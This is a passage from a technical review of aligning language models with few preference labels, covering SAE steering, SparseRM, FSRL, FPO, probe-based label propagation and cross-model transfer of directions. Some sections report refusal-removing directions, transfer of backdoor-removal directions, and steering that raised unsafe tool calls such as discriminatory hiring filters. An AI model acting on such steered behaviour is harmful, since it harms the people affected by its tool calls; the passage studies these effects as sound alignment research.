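Steering helped most with opinion surveys. For Llama, it closed 54% of the gap between the score with no feedback and the score with a comment on every question. For Gemma, it closed 71%. Using up to 150 examples did no better than using 50. On hate speech, steering doubled Llama's score but cut Gemma's from 36.8 to 21.4. Luo and colleagues conclude that steering reduced Llama's false alarms without improving its understanding of the tasks. The best layer to steer varied with the task, the model and the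 point of view, so a developer would need more labelled examples to choose one.

The phrase "50 annotated samples" overstates how much feedback there was and how much of it came from people. Language models wrote the comments for the surveys, while lawyers wrote them for the legal tasks. Only about 39 of the 50 legal examples had a comment.

Luo and colleagues say that their method could work directly on the model's activations, but they didn't test this. The omission matters because the two versions are close relatives. The SAE's decoder is linear, so adding s to the feature activities shifts the reconstruction by

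Ds = (1/50) Σ (x̂_with − x̂_without)

This is a dense direction computed from the SAE's reconstructions instead of the real activations. It therefore leaves out whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, which could be noise or part of what the annotator meant. The method doesn't limit s to a few features, so its success on the surveys is not evidence that opinions depend on only a few.

Prompting also compares better with steering than the table suggests. With ten examples in the prompt instead of three, Llama's score on hate speech rose to 53.8, far above the 30.4 it got from steering with 50 examples. Luo and colleagues suspect that the model picked up surface patterns in the wording of the posts, but a steering direction averaged from 50 posts could reflect such patterns too.

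## Reward models and fine-tuning from few labels

A developer could use a few hundred labels to train a reward model instead of for steering, then score as many new responses as needed with it and fine-tune the language model on those scores. If preferences depend on a few SAE features, a reward model that takes those features as input should need fewer labels than one that doesn't.

### A reward model built on SAE features

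An SAE can make a reward model easier to inspect without saving any labels. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) builds one into a reward model so that people can trace each score to a few features, but trains it on conventional preference datasets. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SparseRM*, set out to train a reward model on only 1,000 preference pairs. Their method has four steps:

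1. Run the language model on each prompt with its preferred response, then with its rejected one, and encode the last token's activation with a public SAE.
2. For each feature, take the share of preferred responses on which it fires and subtract the share of rejected ones. Keep the 128 features with the highest differences and the 128 with the lowest.
3. Take the dot product of the activation with each kept feature's direction, which gives 256 numbers per response.
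4. Train a small network, the reward head, to turn these numbers into a score s.

The loss for each pair is

max(0, γ − (s_preferred − s_rejected))

which falls to zero once the preferred response leads by the margin γ. The head has one hidden layer of 512 units, or about 132,000 weights, and the language model stays frozen. The reward models it competes with train over a hundred times as many weights.

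Step 3 uses the activation itself instead of the SAE's feature activities. In the three-colour example from the first section, the activation is (0.9, 0.3). TopK keeps 0.90 for red and sets green and blue to zero, which loses the second coordinate. The activation's dot products with the red, green and blue directions are 0.90, −0.19 and −0.71, and any two of them are enough to recover both coordinates.

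The researchers tested SparseRM on three preference datasets. PKU-SafeRLHF contains comparisons about safety, Red-Teaming contains attempts to provoke harmful replies, and TruthfulQA contains questions that people often answer wrongly. They compared SparseRM with four full reward models fine-tuned on the same 1,000 pairs. With Gemma-2-9B, SparseRM was the most accurate on TruthfulQA and beat most of the others on the two safety datasets.

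Liu and colleagues also changed the input to the reward head. The table shows the percentage of test pairs for which the reward head scored the preferred response higher.

| Input to the reward head | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities of the selected features | 92.4 | 88.4 | 91.4 |
| Projections onto random directions | 93.0 | 88.0 | 90.7 |
| Projections onto the selected features | 94.4 | 90.2 | 93.6 |
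| The whole activation, without an SAE | 94.7 | 90.3 | 93.6 |

SparseRM gains only 1.4 to 2.9 points from choosing directions with the SAE rather than at random. It loses 0.4 to 2.2 points when trained with the usual logistic loss instead of the margin loss, so the choice of loss matters almost as much. A head that uses the whole activation does as well as SparseRM or slightly better, and SparseRM's accuracy falls when it keeps fewer than 128 features on each side. These results give little support to premise 4, that preferences depend on few enough features for a few labels to identify them.

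### Filtering data for repeated DPO

The reward model, SparseRM, filters training data. In each of five rounds, the language model writes a correct and an incorrect answer to every question. SparseRM discards the pair if it scores the supposedly incorrect answer higher, and DPO trains the language model on the remaining pairs. For safety, the final score is the percentage of 1,000 test pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred response the higher probability. For TruthfulQA, it is the percentage of multiple-choice questions the model answers correctly.

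| Filter, Gemma-2-9B | SafeRLHF | Red-Teaming | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.1 | 58.9 | 62.0 |
| Standard reward model | 78.7 | 59.3 | 62.5 |
| Best other full reward model | 79.3 | 61.2 | 64.7 |
| Dense reward head | 78.7 | 59.5 | 64.9 |
| SparseRM | 79.9 | 60.4 | 65.2 |

DPO scores 1.5 to 3.2 points higher when SparseRM filters the pairs than when they are unfiltered, and 3.2 to 6.1 points higher on the smaller Gemma-2-2B. SparseRM also beats the dense head on all three datasets, although the dense head was at least as accurate on the original test pairs. A score near 80% on 1,000 pairs has a standard error of about 1.3 points, so SparseRM's lead over the dense head could be due to chance.

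Liu and colleagues think that the dense head performs worse on responses the model has written itself. They found that projection onto the 256 directions raised the average cosine similarity between activations on training responses and on generated ones. This is weak evidence, because projection can raise cosine similarities without making a classifier more reliable. The Google DeepMind team, however, found that a dense probe for harmful prompts performed better on unfamiliar data than SAE features did.

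The figure of 1,000 labels also excludes validation data, which added another 1,000 labelled pairs in the safety experiments and about 250 in the TruthfulQA experiment. Even the smallest total is more than twice the maximum that counts as limited feedback.

### Fine-tuning through features

Two other methods use SAE features in fine-tuning itself. Both train on the full UltraFeedback dataset, which has tens of thousands of prompts, so they are more relevant to transparency and compute use than to learning from few labels.

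*The Anatomy of Alignment* introduces Feature Steering with Reinforcement Learning (FSRL), which leaves the language model frozen and trains a small adapter to edit its features. For each activation x, the adapter computes u = Wx + b and outputs

v_i = sign(u_i) max(|u_i| − τ_i, 0)

The adapter changes feature i only when its signal for that feature is strong enough to pass the threshold τ_i. A positive v_i increases the feature's activation, and a negative v_i decreases it. Unlike DSPA's suppression, the edit can also activate an inactive feature, and the adapter learns its edits by gradient descent. Training uses the loss from SimPO, a method related to DPO that scores a response by its average log-probability per token and needs no frozen copy of the model. An L1 penalty keeps the edits sparse.

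On Gemma-2-9B, the adapter reduced the preference loss from 6.09 to 2.46, lower than the 2.74 of a model fully fine-tuned with SimPO, but it ruined the model's replies. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and its score on a school mathematics test fell from 76% to zero. The researchers present FSRL as a tool for diagnosing what preference training rewards, and it works better for that than for fine-tuning.

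On Gemma-2-2B, cancelling the adapter's edits to 15,391 features for style and formatting raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12. Cancelling its edits to 11,143 features for concepts such as honesty and safety raised it only to 2.63. With new adapters trained without the ability to change style features, the 9B model's win rate recovered to 5.6%, still far below where it started. A developer can therefore see that the training signal rewards style, but preventing the adapter from changing style features doesn't produce a good model.

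Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders*, do train the language model's weights, and use the SAE to limit how far it drifts. Their method is Feature-level constrained Preference Optimization (FPO). It averages each feature's activity over a response and measures drift as

D = (1/k) Σ (c_i − c_i,ref)²

where c_i is feature i's average activity in the model being trained and c_i,ref is its average in the original model. The sum runs over the most active features. The loss penalises drift on rejected responses.

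FPO's main benefit is that it used about 17% less memory than TDPO, an earlier method. TDPO limits how far the trained model drifts from the original by comparing their probabilities for every possible next token. For Gemma, that means about 262 million numbers for a text of 1,024 tokens. FPO needs only a few dozen feature activities per response from the original model, and computes them before training starts.

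FPO's quality gains are small. With Gemma-2-2B, its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval was 54.7% against the model before preference training and 51.7% against DPO. AlpacaEval has 805 questions, so 51.7% is within one standard error of a tie.

Yin and colleagues also applied the penalty to chosen features only. When they applied it to features for French, the model's rate of French replies was 3%, compared with 80% without it, while the rates for German and Italian remained at 45% and 50%. A developer might use the same method to try to stop preference training from strengthening flattery. The developer would need texts for identifying the flattery features, and the experiment doesn't show whether FPO could learn the remaining preferences from a few hundred pairs.

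### A dense probe that labels 50,000 pairs

The strongest alternative when labels are scarce does not use an SAE. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) train a dense probe on up to 500 labelled pairs and use it to label 50,000 more. The probe takes the last token's activation in the middle layers as input and estimates how likely each response is to be a preferred one. They label the response with the higher estimate in each new pair as preferred, then fine-tune the language model on the resulting labels with DPO or a similar method. Fitting the probe takes less than a minute.

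The 50,000 new labels contain no information about people's preferences beyond what the probe learned from the first 500. They can still help because a language model has far more weights to fit than a probe. If it is fine-tuned on only 500 pairs, it may learn accidental details of those pairs, while 50,000 varied examples make it learn whatever rule the probe found. If the probe detects exclamation marks instead of flattery, the language model will learn that mistake too.

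On HH-RLHF, the probe agreed with human labels 57% to 62% of the time. Accuracy was 60% to 63% on UltraFeedback and 75% to 80% on Nectar, another preference dataset. These scores are far below SparseRM's 90% or more, but SparseRM was tested on different datasets, where even random directions scored about 90%.

The probe is probably further from the accuracy limit on HH-RLHF than Galatolo and Beloucif argue. They consider it close because annotators agree with one another only about 63% of the time. If each annotator independently picks the better response with probability p, two annotators agree with probability p² + (1 − p)². Agreement of 63% then means that p is about 0.75, so a perfect judge would match about 75% of the labels.

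Asking a language model to judge the pairs is a simpler alternative. On HH-RLHF, none of the models tested, including Qwen3-14B, did meaningfully better than chance. On Nectar, Gemma 3 4B labelled 85% of pairs correctly when asked directly, compared with 78% for a probe on its activations. The probe is therefore most useful for preferences that the model can't judge when asked.

### Does propagating labels help?

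In the fairest test, both methods used the same 500 labels from HH-RLHF. One model was trained on them directly with DPO, and the other was trained on 50,000 pairs labelled by the probe. Another language model, Qwen 2.5 14B, then compared their answers to 500 prompts. Between 24% and 42% of the comparisons were ties.

| Model | Probe labels win | 500 real labels win | Probe's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
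| Qwen3-14B | 47.0% | 28.6% | +18.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 41.2% | 30.2% | +11.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 33.8% | 30.4% | +3.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38.0% | 37.6% | +0.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 27.6% | 30.4% | −2.8 |

The probe labels clearly help Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.2 3B. With 500 prompts, the other three differences could easily be chance.

Some of the advantage may also come from training on more text. The researchers trained other models on the 50,000 pairs with random labels, which contain no information about what people prefer. The DPO models trained with probe labels had only a small edge over these on HH-RLHF. Qwen3-14B, for example, won 47.6% of comparisons and lost 42.6%. The edge was usually larger on Nectar, where the probe is more accurate. Comparing models trained on 50,000 pairs with random labels to models trained on 500 pairs with real labels would show how much the extra text helps by itself.

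The direct method does better than the probe method once it has enough real labels. With the probe still trained on 500 labels, four of the five models did better with the probe than with the direct method on 1,000 labels, but worse than with the direct method on 2,500. Gemma did worse with the probe even at 1,000. With DPO, a probe and 500 labels therefore match roughly 1,000 to 2,000 real labels at best. The probe method did worse than DPO on 50,000 real labels for every model, and four human annotators agreed for the two models they checked.

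The paper reports better results with IPO, a variant of DPO designed to overfit less. On HH-RLHF, IPO with probe labels beat IPO with 50,000 real labels for three of the five models. But on Nectar and UltraFeedback, IPO models trained on probe labels lost to IPO models trained on random labels in all ten comparisons. Labels that are right more often than chance should not do worse than random ones, so IPO was probably damaging the models in these runs. Probe labels may have beaten real labels on HH-RLHF only because IPO did more damage with the real ones.

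A probe on a few SAE features could replace the dense probe in this method, although Galatolo and Beloucif didn't try it. SAE probes brought no meaningful average gain in the 113-dataset comparison described earlier, even with scarce labels, so there is little reason to expect an improvement here.

### Preferences that alignment may erase

Probes and SAE features can distinguish responses people prefer from those they reject only if the model's activations differ between the two. Alignment training can change how much they differ. Galatolo and Beloucif compared the average activation on preferred responses with the average on rejected ones, before and after alignment. On standard preference datasets, the two averages were up to 40% further apart in aligned models.

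The PRISM dataset, which records each annotator's background, gave the opposite result. The researchers grouped its conversations by the annotators' location and age. The base models separated these groups' preferred and rejected responses about as well as they did for standard data, but the aligned versions separated them much less or not at all. Alignment to mainstream preferences seems to have made the models worse at representing other people's preferences.

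The researchers show this with plots of the activations but don't report how much a probe's accuracy falls, so the paper's term "erased" is stronger than the evidence. On the standard datasets, the averages moved further apart while probe accuracy usually changed by less than three points. The separation on PRISM could likewise shrink without a comparable loss of accuracy.

In a follow-up experiment, a probe trained on 500 labels from Africans aged 18 to 24 labeled all of PRISM, about 27,000 pairs. In six of eight settings, the model trained on the probe's labels wrote replies more similar to those in the group's data than a model trained directly on all of the group's own labels did. The similarity score compared text embeddings, which may reflect topic and style more than preference, and nobody from the group judged the replies.

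Other evidence suggests the effect depends on the training method. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* fitted probes to 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs before and after several kinds of preference training, using models that had already learned to follow instructions. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to one prompt.

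| Probe accuracy | Before | After DPO | After GRPO | After KTO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3-3B | 76.6% | 76.7% | 81.8% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 84.4% | 80.3% | 94.6% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 89.0% | 84.7% | 94.8% | 97.0% |

DPO made preferences harder for the probe to detect in two of the three models, even though it trained them on the same kind of preference. The KTO figures may be too favourable because KTO and the probes both used KTO's version of the data.

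The paper also concludes that alignment makes SAEs harder to train, but its figures are mixed. For Qwen3-4B, explained variance rose from 94.1% to 96.9% after DPO. For Llama-3.2-3B, it fell from 93.3% to 70.5% after KTO, but the SAE used layer 11 before KTO and layer 24 after.

### Base or aligned models as the source of features

A developer looking for features or fitting probes can probably use either a base model or an aligned one for a mainstream preference, but the base model is safer for a group whose preferences differ from those in the alignment data. A developer who has labels from such a group could fit the same probe to both versions of the model and compare accuracy on held-out pairs, which would also test the erasure claim directly.

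The base model's SAE may still be usable on the aligned model. Liu and colleagues applied SAEs trained on base models to the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B, and their reward models worked well. But they tested mainstream preferences about safety and truth. Alignment might have removed the features relevant to a minority preference, or only stopped them from differing between preferred and rejected responses. If the features remain, a developer can find them in the base model and use them to steer the aligned model. Otherwise, the developer would have to align the base model again with the group's labels included.

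### The methods compared

The table uses the largest model tested with each method, except for FPO, whose gains were larger on the 2B model than on the 9B one.

| Method and model | Labelled data | Baseline | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| SparseRM, Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 pairs, plus validation | Standard reward model, same pairs | +1.1 to +2.7 points after DPO |
| SparseRM, Gemma-2-9B | 1,000 pairs, plus validation | Dense reward head, same pairs | +0.3 to +1.2 points after DPO |
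| FSRL, Gemma-2-9B | Full UltraFeedback | Unmodified model | Preference loss 6.09 to 2.46, AlpacaEval win rate 34.7% to 0.2% |
| FPO, Gemma-2-2B | Full UltraFeedback | DPO, same data | Wins 51.7% on AlpacaEval |
| Probe labels and DPO, Qwen3-14B | 500 pairs | DPO on the same 500 | Wins 47.0%, loses 28.6% |
| Probe labels and DPO, Qwen3-14B | 500 pairs | DPO on 2,500 real labels | Wins 35.4%, loses 56.4% |
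| Probe labels and DPO, Qwen3-14B | 500 pairs | DPO on 50,000 real labels | Wins 31.6%, loses 65.6% |

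## Using labels collected on one model to align another

The flattery scheme from the first section amounts to a procedure with five steps:

1. Collect about a hundred preference judgements on a small model's replies.
2. Find the few SAE features that explain them.
3. Find the corresponding features in each larger model, by matching, a stitch or a shared dictionary.
4. Turn those features up or down in the larger models.
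5. Check that people prefer the new replies.

No published study appears to have used preferences to choose features in one model, edited their counterparts in another, and tested whether people like the result. *DSPA* uses preference pairs to change a model's replies, but only within one model. *SharedSAE* steers the same features in several models, but doesn't use preferences to choose them. *YaPO* (2026) learns sparse steering vectors from preferences, using SAEs for two Gemma-2 models, and leaves transfer between models to future work.

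### Carrying a direction with unlabelled text

The closest evidence uses dense directions instead of SAE features. Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, fitted linear maps between 11 instruction-tuned models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used these maps to transfer three tools between models, each built with little feedback: a direction that makes a model refuse requests, built from 256 prompts; a direction that picks out correct answers, built from 50 labelled questions; and a sentiment probe, built from 100 labelled reviews.

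The table shows how much of the effect of the target model's own tool was recovered by the tool transferred from another model. For sentiment, it instead shows accuracy, which was 89.5% for the target's own probe. ARC is a set of science questions.

| Text used to fit the map | Refusal | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems only | 2% | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Questions on nine subjects | 54% | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
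| The same, plus unlabelled text like the tool's | 102% | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

Random directions recovered at most 1% of the refusal effect. For refusal, 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts were enough extra text. The ARC score in the middle row is low even though the nine subjects already included 600 ARC questions. Those questions lacked candidate answers, and the correctness direction is applied to a question followed by an answer. For flattery, the text should therefore include whole flattering replies, not just prompts that invite them.

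Armstrong and colleagues explain these results with a coverage score. The fit includes a penalty λ on large weights, which shrinks the map wherever the text varies little. The map keeps a fraction s²/(s² + λ) of each main direction of variation in the source model's activations, where s² is the activations' sum of squares along that direction. The score c is the length of the tool's direction after this shrinkage, divided by its length before. Suppose a flattery direction is (0.6, 0.8), and the map keeps all of the first coordinate and a tenth of the second. That leaves (0.6, 0.08), so c is about 0.61.

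If the two models correspond linearly, the angle θ between the carried direction (averaged over noise) and the target's own satisfies

sin θ ≤ κ √(1 − c²)

where κ is at least 1 and depends on the tool and the pair of models. With κ = 1, raising c from 0.88 to 0.995, as the extra prompts did for refusal, lowers the largest possible angle from 28 to 6 degrees. In practice, refusal directions with a score of at least 0.95 recovered 99% of the effect on average, and those below 0.8 recovered 4%. The score requires no labels from the target, so a developer can compute it before steering anything.

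Good transfer doesn't necessarily save labels, however. A refusal direction built in the target model from the same 16 prompts of each kind recovers 97%, so transferring one from the source saves no labels. The transferred ARC direction performs about as well as one built in the target from 25 labelled questions. But the source direction required 50, and a developer can run those same 50 through the target to build its own direction, which performs better than the transferred one and is the 100% baseline for the comparison.

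Preference pairs can also be reused on another model, so transferring a direction between models has a clear advantage only when the labels can't be reused. For example, a hospital might share a direction but not the confidential conversations used to find it, or the labels might describe what one particular model does.

### From small models to large ones

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, came closer to using SAE features. They chose Gemma-2-2B features for capital letters, dogs and French by reading descriptions, then learned a map from the SAE's feature activations to Gemma-2-9B's activations. Steering the larger model with this map worked better than steering it with a map from the small model's activations. In a separate test, a refusal direction from the small model affected the larger model about as much as the larger model's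 own refusal direction, though the test used only 15 replies at each steering strength. Neither test used preferences.

Their evidence that the two SAEs have linearly related dictionaries is much weaker than their steering results. They tried to rebuild the small model's 16,384 feature directions from the larger model's, and report a total error of about 114. If each direction has length one, as is usual, the total length is √16,384 = 128, so the fit leaves (114/128)², or 79%, of the squared length unexplained. A fit to 3,584 unrelated numbers per feature would leave about 1 − 3,584/16,384, or 78%, so their fit is no better than chance. The random matrices they used for comparison gave much larger errors, probably because those matrices had larger entries.

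Oozeer and colleagues (2025) transferred directions for refusal and for removing backdoors (planted behaviours that a trigger sets off) between models of up to 3 billion parameters. According to Armstrong and colleagues, they fitted their maps on each task's own data. Bello and colleagues add that the maps were mainly nonlinear and that linear ones gave mixed or negative results. Armstrong and colleagues later succeeded with linear maps, which suggests that linearity itself was not the problem.

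### Labels about a model's own behaviour

Some labels depend on the model. In *PRISM*, Bonás, Almeida and colleagues (2026) studied unsafe tool calls, such as a request to a hiring program to exclude applicants from poor neighbourhoods. A well-aligned model makes few such calls, possibly too few to build a direction from, but a smaller or weaker model can supply more examples.

They built directions from 35 scenarios in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, then mapped them to larger models in the same families using harmless text. Subtracting the carried direction reduced unsafe calls by 7.65 percentage points in Ministral-3-14B and 35.15 in Llama-3.1-70B. Their procedure selected no such edit for Qwen3.5-27B, which had made no eligible calls in the tuning scenarios. Adding the direction increased unsafe calls, with very uneven results:

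| Larger model | Carried direction | Own direction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +76.01 | +0.88 |
| Ministral-3-14B | +3.62 | +7.38 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | +27.50 | +76.82 |

The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers tuned the strength of each direction separately. In a control on Llama-3.1-70B, a direction built from shuffled labels increased unsafe calls by 46.50 points, more than the carried direction did, so pushing the model this way may have an effect that has little to do with the labels. Language models did all the judging, and the estimated reduction for Llama-3.1-70B ranged from 12 to 39 points depending on the judge.

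PRISM also shows that tuning can require more labels than transfer saves. Building each direction took 700 responses (35 scenarios in five languages, with four samples of each). Choosing a layer took labels on another 2,560 responses per model, and choosing a strength took 17 more scenarios in each receiving model.

A simpler form of reuse worked about as well as fresh labels. Bonás and colleagues labelled the responses of a compressed copy of each small model, then combined those labels with the original model's activations. The resulting directions had an effect on behaviour within 1.8 points of the effect of directions built from the original's own labels. This is an easy case because a model and its compressed copy are nearly the same, but the result suggests that a small model's labels are worth trying on a large model's activations before building any map.

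Gallifant and colleagues used features to predict a larger model's behavior rather than change it. They fed questions to Gemma-2-2B and trained a classifier on its SAE features to predict whether the instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B would answer correctly. When the prompt included the right background passage, the classifier's macro F1 was above 0.8, about as good as with the larger model's own features. It fell by about 20% when the researchers removed or altered the passage.

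The classifier could help monitor a model whose activations can't be accessed. But its training labels were grades of the larger model's answers, so it did not transfer labels from the small model to the larger one. The small model's features may also reflect how hard a question is for any model, rather than something specific to the larger one.

### Letting a small model label the data

The main rival to all this needs no access to activations. A developer trains a weak model to predict human preferences, has it label new pairs, and fine-tunes a strong model on them. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* builds on a 2025 method by Tao and Li that does this with DPO. It adds a weight for each pair,

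C = 2(σ(s⁺ − s⁻) − 1/2)

where s⁺ and s⁻ are the weak model's scores for the response it prefers and the one it rejects. A gap of 3 gives a weight of 0.91, and a gap of 0.1 gives 0.05, so pairs on which the weak model is unsure hardly count.

This method, with labels for 20% of the data, beat ordinary DPO with human labels for all of it. The weak models had 125 or 500 million parameters, and the strong ones had up to 7 billion. The score was how often a separate reward model rated the aligned model's response above the response from the same model before alignment. A reward model may favour models trained on consistent labels, so human judges might not find the same advantage.

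More importantly, 20% of the data is 34,000 labels, far more than limited feedback would provide. Galatolo and Beloucif's probe might reduce that number, since at best it made 500 labels as useful as 1,000 to 2,000. Its labels are attached to text, so a probe on a small model could label pairs for a large one.

Labelling with a weak model works for any strong model that a developer can fine-tune, even if the two models have different tokenizers or architectures. Unlike feature steering, it changes the strong model's weights and doesn't identify which concept the labels were about. For a developer who mainly wants better replies from few labels, a weak labeller is simpler to try.

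### A budget for five models

Suppose a developer wants to reduce flattery in five models of one to two billion parameters, and 100 preference pairs are enough to find the relevant feature. Each model then needs about 200 more judgements to set the strength of the change and check the result, because that many comparisons give an 80% chance of detecting a preference for the new replies if people prefer them 60% of the time.

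*SharedSAE* trained its four-model dictionary in about four hours on one GPU and attached another model in 45 to 49 minutes. We assume that a separate SAE takes about an hour to train and that someone reads 20 candidate features per dictionary.

| Cost | Separate SAEs, new pairs for each model | Separate SAEs, same pairs | Shared dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference pairs | 500 | 100 | 100 |
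| Checks | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Features to read | 100 | 100 | 20 |
| SAE training | 5 hours | 5 hours | 4.8 hours |

Reusing the same 100 labelled pairs for all five models saves 400 judgements compared with labelling new pairs for each. This works with either a shared dictionary or five separate SAEs, but with a shared dictionary the developer reads 80 fewer features and chooses features only once.

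As a share of all judgements, reusing the pairs saves

400 / (5 × (100 + V))

Sharing labels saves 80% of the judgements if the features aren't checked, 27% if 200 replies are graded to check each feature, and 16% if 400 are graded, as Jørgensen and Hansen did. It saves 100 labels in each of the four receiving models, so the saving disappears if a carried feature needs 100 more checks in each than a feature chosen locally. Compared with using separate SAEs with the same pairs, sharing saves no judgements, and any extra checking makes it require more.

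Reusing labels helps most when labelling costs much more than checking the results, for instance when specialists label the pairs and a language model does the checking. But a language model that can check the results could often have labelled the pairs too, unless nobody could describe the preference before seeing the specialists' labels.

### When the larger model has a finer concept

A flattery feature found in a small model and transferred to another may detect compliments but miss agreement with a user's mistaken proof. Reducing the feature's activation could then be worse than doing nothing. The model would still agree with mistaken proofs, but with fewer compliments, users would have less reason to suspect that its answers were skewed toward pleasing them.

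The coverage score would not detect this because it depends only on the tool and the source model's activations. It can be close to 1 even if the target has a part of the concept that the source lacks. Average transfer scores can hide such a gap too. In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, probes trained on the pooled activations of four models had an average AUC of 0.966 on those models and 0.959 on a fifth. For biased text, however, the AUC was at least 0.956 on each of the four models but only 0.853 on the fifth.

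### When a feature has the same meaning but another effect

Features chosen because they predict labels are good for detecting a concept, but not necessarily for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions within single models, setting the strengths so that each direction disturbed unrelated text equally. The direction that best detected truthful answers changed the model's preference for those answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference in average activations did.

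The gap between detecting a concept and steering with it can widen across models. For a concept called "unknown", meaning that the model cannot produce a correct answer, transferred probes kept 89% to 96% of their above-chance performance. Transferred steering directions produced only 30% to 79% as many extra "I don't know" replies to questions on which the model was wrong and unsure. *Convergence Without Understanding* reports a more extreme case, in which a probe for whether a model's answer is correct transferred between models with only 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome. Removing the information the probe relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers.

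*SharedSAE*'s correlation of 0.48 between features' effects in different models fits this pattern. A developer should therefore choose among candidate features by steering the target model with each one, not by how well each predicts the labels. The test should include random directions of the same strength. Armstrong and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour, mapped across four model families, changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

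### When every model gets the same mistake

Suppose the hundred labels lead the developer to the wrong feature 10% of the time. For example, if the labelers dislike caveats, the developer might suppress warnings instead of flattery. If the developer collects labels independently for each of five models and chooses a feature for each one separately, the chance that at least one choice is wrong is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, and the chance that all five are wrong is 1 in 100,000. If the developer makes one choice and applies it to all five models, there is a 10% chance that all five go wrong, and otherwise none do. The expected number of faulty models is the same in both cases.

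Mistakes are easier to notice when models make them independently. If four models give warnings and a fifth doesn't, the fifth stands out. But if all five have stopped giving warnings, comparing them won't reveal the problem, and using one model to review another's replies loses much of its benefit. Using the same labelled pairs with a separate SAE for each model avoids copying a mistake in one SAE's dictionary, but it still copies any bias in the labels. A weak labeller's errors also carry over to each model, and weighting labels by confidence makes this worse when the labeller is confidently wrong.

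Models may already fail in similar ways. *Convergence Without Understanding* found that models' representations were more alike on problems that at most four of 14 models solved (0.897 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on problems that at least ten solved (0.830). This is weak evidence of shared mistakes because the pattern reversed for mathematics. Models with random weights were also more alike overall than trained ones, which further weakens the evidence.

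A developer could use 100 of the 400 saved judgements for a second set of pairs, with replies from a different model and labels from different people. If the second set identifies a different feature, the developer will find the problem before editing five models. If both sets identify the same feature, the result is less likely to come from chance errors or the habits of one group of annotators, but it could still reflect a bias that both groups share.
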